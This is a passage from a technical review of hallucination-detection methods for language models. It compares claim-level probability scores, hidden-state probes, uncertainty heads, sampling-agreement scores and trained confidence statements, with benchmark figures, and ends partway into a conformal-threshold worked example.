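| Jais 13b, English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6b, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13b, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
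| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Vikhr 7b, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

CCP came first in every row, by margins of 0.01 to 0.07. The reported error ranges were mostly 0.02 to 0.06, so the smaller margins are weak evidence on their own. The method was far from reliable. At an AUROC of 0.66, it ranks about a third of the true-false pairs in the wrong order. It did worst on the two OpenAI models, whose interface returned only five alternatives per token.

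On the 100 Vicuna claims with human labels, CCP reached an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.65 to 0.69 for the other scores. FActScore reached 0.72, even though it could use Wikipedia. This comparison somewhat favors CCP, because FActScore gives only a yes or a no and AUROC rewards finer gradations. The 0.06 gap between them could also be due to chance, since the sample has about 30 false claims.

In further tests on Vicuna's English biographies, replacing the product over words with a geometric mean, an ordinary mean or a minimum lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 or 0.02. Giving the entailment model the whole sentence so far, instead of just the claim's own words, lowered it by 0.07, because the model then labelled too many alternatives as equivalent. An entailment model with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million. The extra running time was 3% with the smaller model and 8% with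 the larger one, not counting extracting and matching claims.

All the scores got worse as the team included more of each biography. The team suggests that models begin with easy, well-known facts and move on to harder ones. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested other detectors on other data and found that neither the rate of false claims nor the quality of detection got systematically worse towards the end of an answer. However, it had too few answers with more than a dozen claims to draw firm conclusions about them, and a decline would matter most in those answers.

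### What later tests found

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the grader. CCP was best in English, Arabic and Russian, with an AUROC of 0.74 on Mistral's biographies against 0.65 for the product of token probabilities. In Chinese it tied with P(True) at 0.61. The benchmark also scored whole answers in other tasks, grouped by length. The product's prediction-rejection ratio fell from 0.71 for answers of one or two characters to 0.26 for answers of more than 210 characters. CCP's fell from 0.59 to 0.36, while the best methods based on repeated sampling reached 0.62 to 0.64 on the longest answers.

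In an independent test, *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) found a smaller advantage that required much more computation. They collected 4,873 short answers from four open models in English, French, Spanish and German. They cut the text at function words and punctuation instead of using a language model to extract claims. Cutting the text this way took 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers.

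| Score | AUROC | Extra time, as a share of generation time |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 124% |
| Entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 0.732 | 0.5% |

They tried four aggregation rules and again found the product best. But their pieces of text averaged only about five tokens, so length had little chance to hurt the product's performance. CCP was weaker outside English, especially in Spanish, because the entailment model was built for English. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true claims, it caught 48% of the false ones. At a threshold where 80% of the flags were right, it caught only 23.5% of the false claims. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, since the team removed every answer on which its two automatic graders disagreed.

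Methods trained on labelled examples do better than untrained scores. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) attached a small trained network to Mistral 7B and tested it on eight topics, from biographies to landmarks. The network beat CCP on all eight, although CCP was the best untrained score or tied for best on each. On biographies, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.66 for the network, 0.50 for CCP and 0.29 for guessing. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.93 for trained probes on names and other entities in long answers, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for perplexity and entropy.

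Even a score that ranks well needs a threshold before a program can act on it, and thresholds do not transfer well from one kind of task to another. Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds for the length-normalised probability of Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions, each meant to catch a target share of the errors. The share actually caught was off by an average of 3 percentage points when they set the thresholds on other trivia questions from the same collection, and by 10 when they set them on mathematics problems.

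### Confident and wrong

All of these scores are functions of the model's own probabilities, so like semantic entropy they miss falsehoods that the model has learned. If it learned the wrong opening year for the airport, it may give "2019" a probability of 0.97 and "2020" only 0.02. The product is high, the entropy is low, and the CCP of the year is 0.97/0.99 = 0.98. Changing the formula would not help, because a true claim and a false one with the same probabilities would still get the same score. Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the score is of little use for events after the model's training data ends. CCP also errs in both directions on two claims that FActScore mislabelled, giving "Van Gogh was a pastor" an uncertainty of just 0.14 and the correct claim about Heisenberg 1.0.

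A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it otherwise answers correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then reworded the prompt, for instance as a request from a child working on a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. For each measure of certainty, including the probability of the first answer token and semantic entropy, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range, 9% to 43%, and also found many correct answers with low certainty.

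Training a model to follow instructions made high-probability errors more common. In one setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion. These experiments deliberately excluded falsehoods that the model had learned as facts, so they do not measure how common those are. In the errors they do cover, the model could produce the right answer under another prompt, but the probability of the wrong answer did not indicate that it was wrong.

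## What do hidden states show about a false span that probabilities miss?

Once a model has begun a false name, it usually assigns high probabilities to the tokens that complete it. Snel and Oh measured this in 2025, according to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026). Entropy detected the first token of a false span with an AUROC near 0.8, but it was close to chance on the remaining tokens.

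Hidden states seem to keep more of the signal that a span is false than probabilities do. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on the first tokens of false spans and 0.72 to 0.74 on later ones. The comparison with probabilities is rough because the two studies used different data.

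### How a probe is trained and read

The simplest probe is a logistic regression on the hidden states of one layer. Researchers run the language model over labelled text, save the hidden state $h_i$ of every token at that layer, and fit a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

is high for tokens labelled false and low for the others. The language model itself stays unchanged. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 parameters, and scoring a token takes so little computation that a program can do it while the model writes.

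A score of 0.9 means the hidden state resembles those of tokens labelled false in the training data. The resemblance may come from falsehood, or from something else that false tokens tend to have in common, such as appearing in rare names.

### Labelling entities by web search

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag false entities (people, organisations, places, dates and citations). They chose entities over claims because an entity has clear boundaries in the text. A probe can score an entity as soon as it appears, whereas a claim extractor needs the complete sentence.

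Their prompts came from LongFact and from a new set, about ten times larger, of prompts for long answers on specialist topics, famous people, court cases and scholarly references. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The team counted the last two labels as false, so a true but obscure name could count as an error if the search found nothing about it.

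In one check of the labels, a human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In another, Claude found 729 of 904 errors (81%) planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

### A loss for spans that are only partly wrong

Claude's spans are often longer than the actual error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong. If every token inherits the label of its span, the training penalises the probe for giving "born" and "in" low scores. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two terms:

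$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_s \text{BCE}\Big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty of $-\log p$ when the label $y$ is 1 (false) and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0. The first sum runs over all tokens $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 10 inside a marked entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens lie outside entities. The second sum runs over the marked spans $s$ and uses only the highest token score in each.

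Suppose the probe gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90. If the date is false, the unweighted penalties per token are 3.00, 3.00, 2.30 and 0.11, so the first sum pushes up the scores of the harmless words. The span term is only 0.11, because one high score is enough to keep it low. If the date is true, the span term rises to 2.30, because a single high score in a true span is a false alarm.

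During training, $\omega$ moves from 0 to 1. The token term gives the probe a steady signal at the start, and the span term later lets it concentrate on the informative token. When the probe is used, an entity's score is also the maximum of its tokens' scores.

### Results against entropy and semantic entropy

The team tested a plain linear probe and a version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices inserted into the layers below the probe. The adapters change the hidden states so that false entities become easier to detect. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

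| Test set | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probe's training data contained no HealthBench or MATH answers. MATH solutions have no entities to mark, so each solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. The result suggests that the probe detects something broader than invented names, though it covers whole solutions rather than individual steps. Probes that judge single reasoning steps, discussed later, need different labels.

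Results for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B were less one-sided. Plain entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy slightly beat the probe on MATH. The probes' clearest advantage is on long text.

Adapters also alter what the model writes. The team limited this by penalizing shifts in next-token probabilities away from the original model's. With a medium penalty, the 8B model's adapter probe still reached 0.89 on LongFact, and a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the altered model's answers about half the time (52.8%).

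The probes score higher against Claude's labels than the error rates from the audit should allow. Suppose Claude made mistakes on ordinary answers at the rates measured with planted errors, and these mistakes were unrelated to the probes' scores. Even a perfect detector would then score at most about 0.82 by the label-noise formula given earlier, whatever the share of false entities. The probes reached 0.91 on long text. Either Claude labels ordinary answers more accurately than planted errors, or the probes have partly learned to predict Claude's mistakes, which is possible because Claude labelled both the training and the test data.

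A high AUROC also leaves many errors undetected. On LongFact, the 70B model's linear probe caught 65% of the false entities and its adapter probe caught 72%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. That 10% excludes false alarms outside the marked entities. In a test on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

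Probes trained only on short trivia answers were about 0.10 behind on long answers, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on trivia. Short answers are therefore a poor substitute for long ones in training, although they are much cheaper to label.

### Uncertainty heads score whole claims

An entity probe does not provide a way to score a claim whose words are scattered over a sentence. Shelmanov and colleagues do this with a trained network called an uncertainty head, which beat claim-conditioned probability in the tests described earlier. For every token, it takes the attention weights from that token to the few tokens before it, across all of the model's layers, and the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. A marker indicates which tokens belong to the claim. A small transformer processes the whole answer, averages its output over the claim's tokens and turns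 the average into one score. The network thus learns how to score the claim from its tokens instead of using a fixed formula such as the product or the minimum.

GPT-4o split the training answers into claims and judged each one, reasoning at length before giving a one-word verdict. It could label general statements "unknown". Labelling one model's answers to 3,300 biography prompts cost about $100. The head has around 10 million parameters and added 5% to the running time, not counting claim extraction.

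A head trained only on biographies also worked on other topics. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve for Mistral 7B. Random guessing would score the same as the share of claims that are false.

| Topic | Guessing | Claim-conditioned probability | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
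| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Adding the other topics to the training data raised these scores by at most 0.02. A head trained only on English for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.44 on German biographies, compared with 0.31 for claim-conditioned probability.

The head does not use hidden states. Adding them to the attention weights and probabilities lowered the score on held-out biographies from 0.64 to 0.59. Networks that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, which the team attributes to how much topic-specific information hidden states contain.

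Attention weights can carry a signal without training. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B was asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait and answered a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One attention head that normally gave high weight to the preceding token gave it far less at "falcon". The method finds such heads automatically and combines their weights with token probabilities, adding less than 1% computation, but it produces only one score for the whole answer.

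### Nonlinear probes and larger detectors

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced it with a small multilayer network on the same kind of entity data. On long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the reported AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but on medical answers it fell from 0.96 to 0.95. These results are doubtful because the table gives identical four-digit values for AUROC and accuracy in every probe row, although the two measure different things.

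Other tests give little reason to expect a multilayer network to outperform a linear probe. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested several classifiers on Qwen's hidden states for multiple-choice questions. The multilayer network scored 0.78 and the linear probe 0.83.

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) instead trained whole language models as detectors. The detector scores each token of a finished text without access to the model that wrote it, so it also works on text from closed models. The training data came from four critic models, which marked wrong passages in GPT-4o-mini's mathematical solutions. The team mapped these passages to tokens and weighted each critic by how well it agreed with stronger models on a validation set.

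GPT-5 and o3 supplied the test labels. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached a token-level F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 64, up from 10 before training. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than fifty times its size, scored 55 when asked to find the errors itself. Larger detectors scored little higher than the smallest, with the 8-billion-parameter one reaching 65, but they wrongly flagged fewer tokens in correct solutions, 1.3% compared with 5.2%.

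### One model's hidden states and another model's errors

Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on the model that wrote the text has only a small advantage over probes on other models. The advantage should be large if hidden states contain a private record of a model's doubts. They trained adapter probes on five models and had each model read the others' answers. The AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. Probes on larger models did better on all the models' answers.

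In October 2026, Gupta and Buscaldi reported that an outside model's hidden states can be better for detecting where errors start than those of the model that wrote the text. Their classifiers label each token as the start of a false span, its continuation or neither. For text by Mistral 7B, they compared classifiers on Mistral's own hidden states with classifiers on those of the smaller SmolLM2 as it read the same text. For detecting the start of a false span, the best classifier on SmolLM2 had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242, compared with 0.221 for the best one on Mistral and 0.005 for guessing.

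The advantage is slight and may not be real. The outside model did better with three of five classifier designs, the test set contained only 57 starts of false spans, and the team ran each experiment once. They chose which layers to read by how differently each represented true and false text, but randomly chosen layers later did about as well. It is safer to conclude from both studies that much of the signal is available to any capable model that reads the text.

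### Do models know when they are wrong?

A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that a model "knows" when it is wrong, although reports of accurate probes often claim this. A probe can be accurate for less interesting reasons, which several studies have tested.

The probe may only be detecting features of the question. A model will probably answer wrongly when asked about an event after its training data ends, and a classifier can predict this from "2025" in the question, without hidden states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers that had only the question's text, topic and expected difficulty. The probes used the hidden state just before the answer began. The benchmark included obscure older facts, such as the Best Actor winner at the 1968 Academy Awards, so that questions about older facts were not always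 easy.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correctness beat the best text-only classifier by at most 3 percentage points of accuracy, a difference within the noise. On Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two other question sets, and the probe kept most of its signal when transferred between datasets. Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer wrongly, while the reports on the other models describe no such training. Whether a probe finds self-knowledge may therefore depend on how developers trained the model.

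Li and colleagues used a stricter control, testing whether hidden states improved a classifier that already had other signals. They asked models for the catalogue numbers of known software weaknesses and attack techniques, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.944. A classifier that combined the answer's text, the token probabilities, repeated samples, stated confidence and the prompt reached 0.989, and adding hidden states raised it only to 0.991. A text classifier that saw only the number's characters reached 0.983, though the same numbers could appear in the training and test data, which probably helped it. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer's text is less revealing, hidden states added 0.03 to 0.04.

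Another control replaces the model's own hidden states with those of a different model reading the same question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own states generally predicted whether it would answer correctly no better than the other model's states did. The models compared were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could do well by learning which questions are hard for every model. On the questions where two models differed, a model's own states had a small advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

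### Familiarity or truth?

The most informative way to test a probe is to check which kinds of error it catches. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can be wrong because it has learned nothing about a subject or because it has learned a misleading association. For example, it may guess a city when asked where an unknown person was born, but answer "Chicago" for Barack Obama because the two names often appear together in its training text.

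They put 12,293 factual prompts to LLaMA-3-8B and sorted the wrong answers by how heavily each depended on the prompt's subject. To measure this, they blocked the attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and recorded how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then tested how well each signal separated each kind of error from correct answers, training a separate probe for each kind.

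| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Popularity here is the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. It contains no information about the answer, yet it detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do, so on these errors the probes could mostly be detecting unfamiliarity with the subject. On associated errors, neither popularity nor probability helps, but the best probe scores 0.69, which suggests that hidden states carry a weak additional signal.

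Associated errors, which probes detect poorly, made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Another 34% of answers about the most popular subjects were unassociated errors, so almost three in ten errors on those subjects were associated.

Work on Polish models suggests the same. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) interprets the internal signal as familiarity with an entity rather than truth, and *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) describes models that recognise an entity long before they have reliable facts about it.

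There is also little evidence of a single internal marker for falsehood. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) derives a "correctness" direction for each of three benchmarks by averaging the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers over fifty questions. In two of the three models compared, the directions for science questions, biology questions and popular misconceptions were almost at right angles to one another. A direction learned from science questions helped with similar exam subjects but failed on misconceptions. The paper now has the more cautious title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

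The entity probes' success on mathematics is evidence that they detect more than unfamiliar names, because an unfamiliar name cannot explain a wrong calculation. But the study compared the probes only with entropy, perplexity, semantic entropy and the model's own assessment of its text, none of which controls for how well known a name is. The study also labeled unconfirmed names as false, which could have trained the probes to detect obscurity. A high probe score on a name is still a good reason to check it, but a low score on a famous name is much weaker evidence that the statement is true.

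### What entity probes leave out

Many false statements contain no false entity. "Willy Brandt designed Berlin Brandenburg Airport" is wrong, but the politician and the airport are both real (the airport bears Brandt's name). The error is in the word "designed", and the strong association between the names may make the sentence look like a recalled fact. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reliably catch such errors. Claude sometimes marked longer phrases, such as an invented "at his residence in San Diego" in a legal text, and the probes detected some of these. An uncertainty head is better suited to relations because it scores all the words of a claim together.

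Methods that score what the model wrote cannot detect omissions. If a travel brief doesn't mention that the traveller needs a visa, the omission leaves no false token to score. Detecting contradictions of a supplied document is also a separate problem, because a detector has to compare the answer with that document.

The last gap is in detecting errors of inference. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, and separately asked for the fact that rules out the wrong one and the fact that fits the right one. One version of Claude answered both factual questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist. In those cases, the scientist it chose was a real person about whom it had the relevant fact, so a signal of familiarity would give little warning.

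## Which claim scores work best, and can they carry a guarantee?

Claim scores can be computed without token probabilities or hidden states, either by comparing several sampled answers or by having the model rate its confidence in its own claims. In tests on biographies and encyclopedic topics, sampling has usually been best at separating true claims from false ones, but it multiplies the computation needed for an answer. With labelled examples, a program can set a threshold on any claim score to limit how often a false claim remains in the answer, although this usually means deleting true claims too.

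### Counting the answers that support a claim

The simplest sampling score is the share of sampled answers that support a claim. For a claim $c$ and answers $r_1, \dots, r_N$ to the same prompt,

$$S(c)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[r_i\Rightarrow c]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if answer $r_i$ implies the claim and 0 if it does not. An entailment model or a language model decides each case. With five answers the score has only six possible values, so many claims tie.

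Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, used a graph to separate tied claims. The graph has a node for each answer and a node for each distinct claim, and a line joins every claim to the answers that support it. A claim's closeness centrality is the number of other nodes divided by the sum of the shortest distances to them. Take four invented answers about Berlin Brandenburg Airport:

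| Claim | Supporting answers | Share | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It serves Berlin | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| It is named after Willy Brandt | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| It has two runways | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| It has three runways | 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Each runway claim has one supporting answer. The true claim gets the higher closeness because its supporting answer, answer 1, also contains the widely shared claim about Brandt, which answer 4 lacks. On biographies, with ten answers per prompt, closeness reached an AUROC of 0.855 for GPT-4 and 0.898 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.839 and 0.852 for counting supporting answers.

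This advantage almost disappeared when Bouchard and colleagues compared the methods on newer models in 2026. In all ten of their combinations of model and dataset, the best graph score and the best counting score differed by no more than 0.01. This is probably because they averaged the entailment model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes, and averaging probabilities already breaks most ties.

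The graph also takes more computation, because the model must split every sampled answer into claims and merge the lists. For an answer with 25 claims and ten samples, their formulas give the amounts of computation below. The third method turns each claim into a question and checks whether six answers to it agree.

| Method | Extra texts to generate | Comparisons | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting support | 11 | 250 | 0.67–0.79 |
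| Graph | 31 | about 750 | 0.66–0.80 |
| One question per claim | 176 | 125 | 0.56–0.65 |

Using more than five samples brought negligible gains, so counting needs only about six extra texts. Bouchard and colleagues recommend counting as the default. When they removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. They did not test token probabilities or trained probes at the claim level.

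### When every answer repeats the mistake

Agreement between samples is evidence of truth only if errors vary from one sample to the next. As with semantic entropy, a falsehood the model learned in training will recur in every sample. Errors can also repeat because a long answer tends to stay consistent with its own beginning, as *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes. In the paper's example, a model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. Several samples contain similar false biographies, yet the model gives inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession.

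Their interrogative method uses this difference. It samples five long answers, splits them into claims and has the model write up to three questions about each claim. The model answers each question several times in a separate session, without seeing the biography. The method then estimates how far these short answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The final score combines this estimate with the share of long answers that support the claim. A contradicted claim also lowers confidence in the claims after it, by an amount that shrinks with distance.

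The published formula for the last step looks wrong. It defines uncertainty as the share of supporting answers multiplied by the contradiction penalty, so a claim with less support would count as less uncertain. The experiments presumably used a corrected version.

The test covered 50 people and 50 topics from LongFact. These are average AUROCs for the five open models:

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
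|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Counting support | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Graph closeness | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Interrogation | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The gap between the token-based scores and the sampling scores is much larger than the gain from interrogation. On GPT-4o's biographies, interrogation scored about the same as the graph method (0.748 against 0.749) but used about 47% more tokens, and the graph method already uses many.

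Bouchard and colleagues got poor results with questions, but they checked only whether the short answers agreed with one another. Fan and colleagues check whether the answers contradict the claim, and they keep the support count. Their method can expose a story that the model invented to fit an early mistake, but not a falsehood it has learned, because the model will probably repeat that falsehood when asked about it separately.

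### Asking the model for a number

Asking a model how confident it is takes much less compute than sampling, but models not trained to state their confidence have not done it well. When Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its confidence in each claim as it extracted them, the AUROC was 0.54, close to guessing. Asking after all the claims had been extracted raised it to 0.70, still well below the 0.84 for counting. In the 2026 comparison, stated confidence did worse than counting and the graph but better than questions. It did better in the small test of DeepSeek Flash described earlier, so newer models may have improved.

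Training helps. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two small open models to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with reference text and gives it a factuality $f$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to the same range, the reward for a sentence depends on

$$f\log c+(1-f)\log(1-c)$$

This expression is largest when $c = f$, so the best strategy is to state the sentence's actual factuality. For a completely false sentence, the penalty is 2.30 for a stated 9 out of 10 and 0.69 for a 5, so training penalizes confident errors most. The team also trained a version with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The two outputs in each pair contained the same sentences, but one had the correct scores and the other had random wrong ones.

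For a fair comparison, every method scored the same text, generated by Llama 3 8B. The sampling method was LUQ, which measures how well the sampled answers support each sentence. Neither dataset below was used in training.

| Score | Brier, biographies | Rank correlation, biographies | Brier, PopQA | Rank correlation, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, untrained | 0.212 | 0.108 | 0.188 | 0.183 |
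| Sampling (LUQ) | 0.200 | 0.638 | 0.167 | 0.625 |
| Stated, trained with DPO | 0.090 | 0.656 | 0.096 | 0.631 |

The rank correlation measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of factuality. On this measure, the trained model is only slightly better than LUQ, which uses sampling. Its Brier score is far better, but the model learned from thousands of labelled examples, while LUQ had none to correct its scores with.

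The main advantage is speed, since tagging the answers to 792 prompts took about a twentieth of the time LUQ needed. Combining both scores raised the rank correlation by about 0.05, so sampling still adds information. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it scores whole sentences, which may contain several claims.

*Think Through Uncertainty* trains a confidence for each atomic claim, using a method called CURE. The obvious approach is to reward true claims and accurate confidence together, but in the experiments this led to overconfidence. As accuracy improved, most claims in the training data were true, and about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. CURE therefore trains in stages:

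1. The model learns to list relevant claims that can be checked, with a confidence for each.
2. It learns from pairs of outputs that make the same claims, one of which has its confidence corrected to match a fact-check.
3. It learns to make more true claims, while the training update leaves out the tokens that express confidence.

On FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts, Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.667 with staged training, compared with 0.62 with joint training and 0.541 for the original model's token probabilities. On biographies, the trained model made fewer false claims but was no better at identifying the ones that remained. The share of correct claims rose from 46% to 66%, but the AUROC fell slightly from 0.691 to 0.676, and calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189.

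### A test with exact answers

Most of these results rely on a language model to label claims, and its mistakes can distort the comparison. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoid the problem with SALT, a benchmark whose long answers each have exactly one correct form. A program generates the tasks and compares the answers with the solution, character by character. The six main tasks are:

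- multiplying two matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another
- predicting the output of a Python function
- deducing truth values from logical formulas
- translating a DNA sequence into its complement
- collecting all the words of one kind, such as animals, from a passage

The SALT benchmark scores small units, such as one matrix entry, and whole lines. In tests on more than 50 models, scores computed from token probabilities beat stated confidence at both calibration and ranking. The sum of the log probabilities (equivalent for ranking to the product of the token probabilities) ranked best. These results may not carry over to prose, where a model can split probability between different phrasings of the same claim. This is a major weakness of token probabilities, but it rarely matters in SALT because each answer has only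 one correct wording. The main results do not include sampling.

Ranking was weakest within a single answer, where a user would most need it. Many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70 for small units in that setting. Jiang and colleagues pooled claims about 100 people or topics, so their high AUROCs may partly reflect which subjects the model knows well. A reader with only one report to check could see less benefit.

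Amit and colleagues also compared otherwise identical models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of correct units by 78% in relative terms but lowered the AUROC by 23%. It also improved calibration, but they attributed this to the higher accuracy, based on a statistical analysis. A reasoning model may therefore make fewer errors while its token probabilities become less useful for finding them.

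### From a threshold to a guarantee

None of these scores is reliable enough for a user to accept every claim that scores above a round number such as 0.9. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) showed how to choose a threshold so that, after removing the claims that score below it, the answer has at least a chosen probability of containing no false claims. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that derives guarantees from labelled examples without assuming the scores are accurate.

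Let $\alpha$ be the tolerated failure rate, for example 0.2. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect $n$ answers, split them into claims, score every claim and label it true or false. These are the calibration answers.
2. For each answer $i$, record $r_i$, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. If it has no false claims, use the lowest possible score. Deleting every claim scored $r_i$ or less would remove all the false claims from that answer.
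3. Sort these values and set the threshold $\hat q$ to the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ (the brackets mean rounding up).
4. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above $\hat q$.

The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, with an unknown score $r_{n+1}$. If the new answer is the same kind of case as the calibration answers, $r_{n+1}$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ values. The chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore $k/(n+1)$. In that case it is no higher than $\hat q$, and the filter deletes every false claim. If there are no ties,

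$$\Pr(\text{no false claim remains})=\Pr(r_{n+1}\le \hat q)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

Because $k$ is rounded up by less than one, the probability is also at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$, so the threshold is not much stricter than necessary. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, so even random scores would give the same guarantee, but the filter would have to delete far more true claims.

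Suppose a travel company has labelled nine briefs, and their highest-scoring false claims scored 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For $\alpha=0.2$, $k$ is 8 and the threshold is 0.70. For $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 9 and the threshold is 0.90. Applied to the Berlin claims with Method A's scores from the beginning, the two thresholds give:

| Claim | True? | Score | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=0.1$ |
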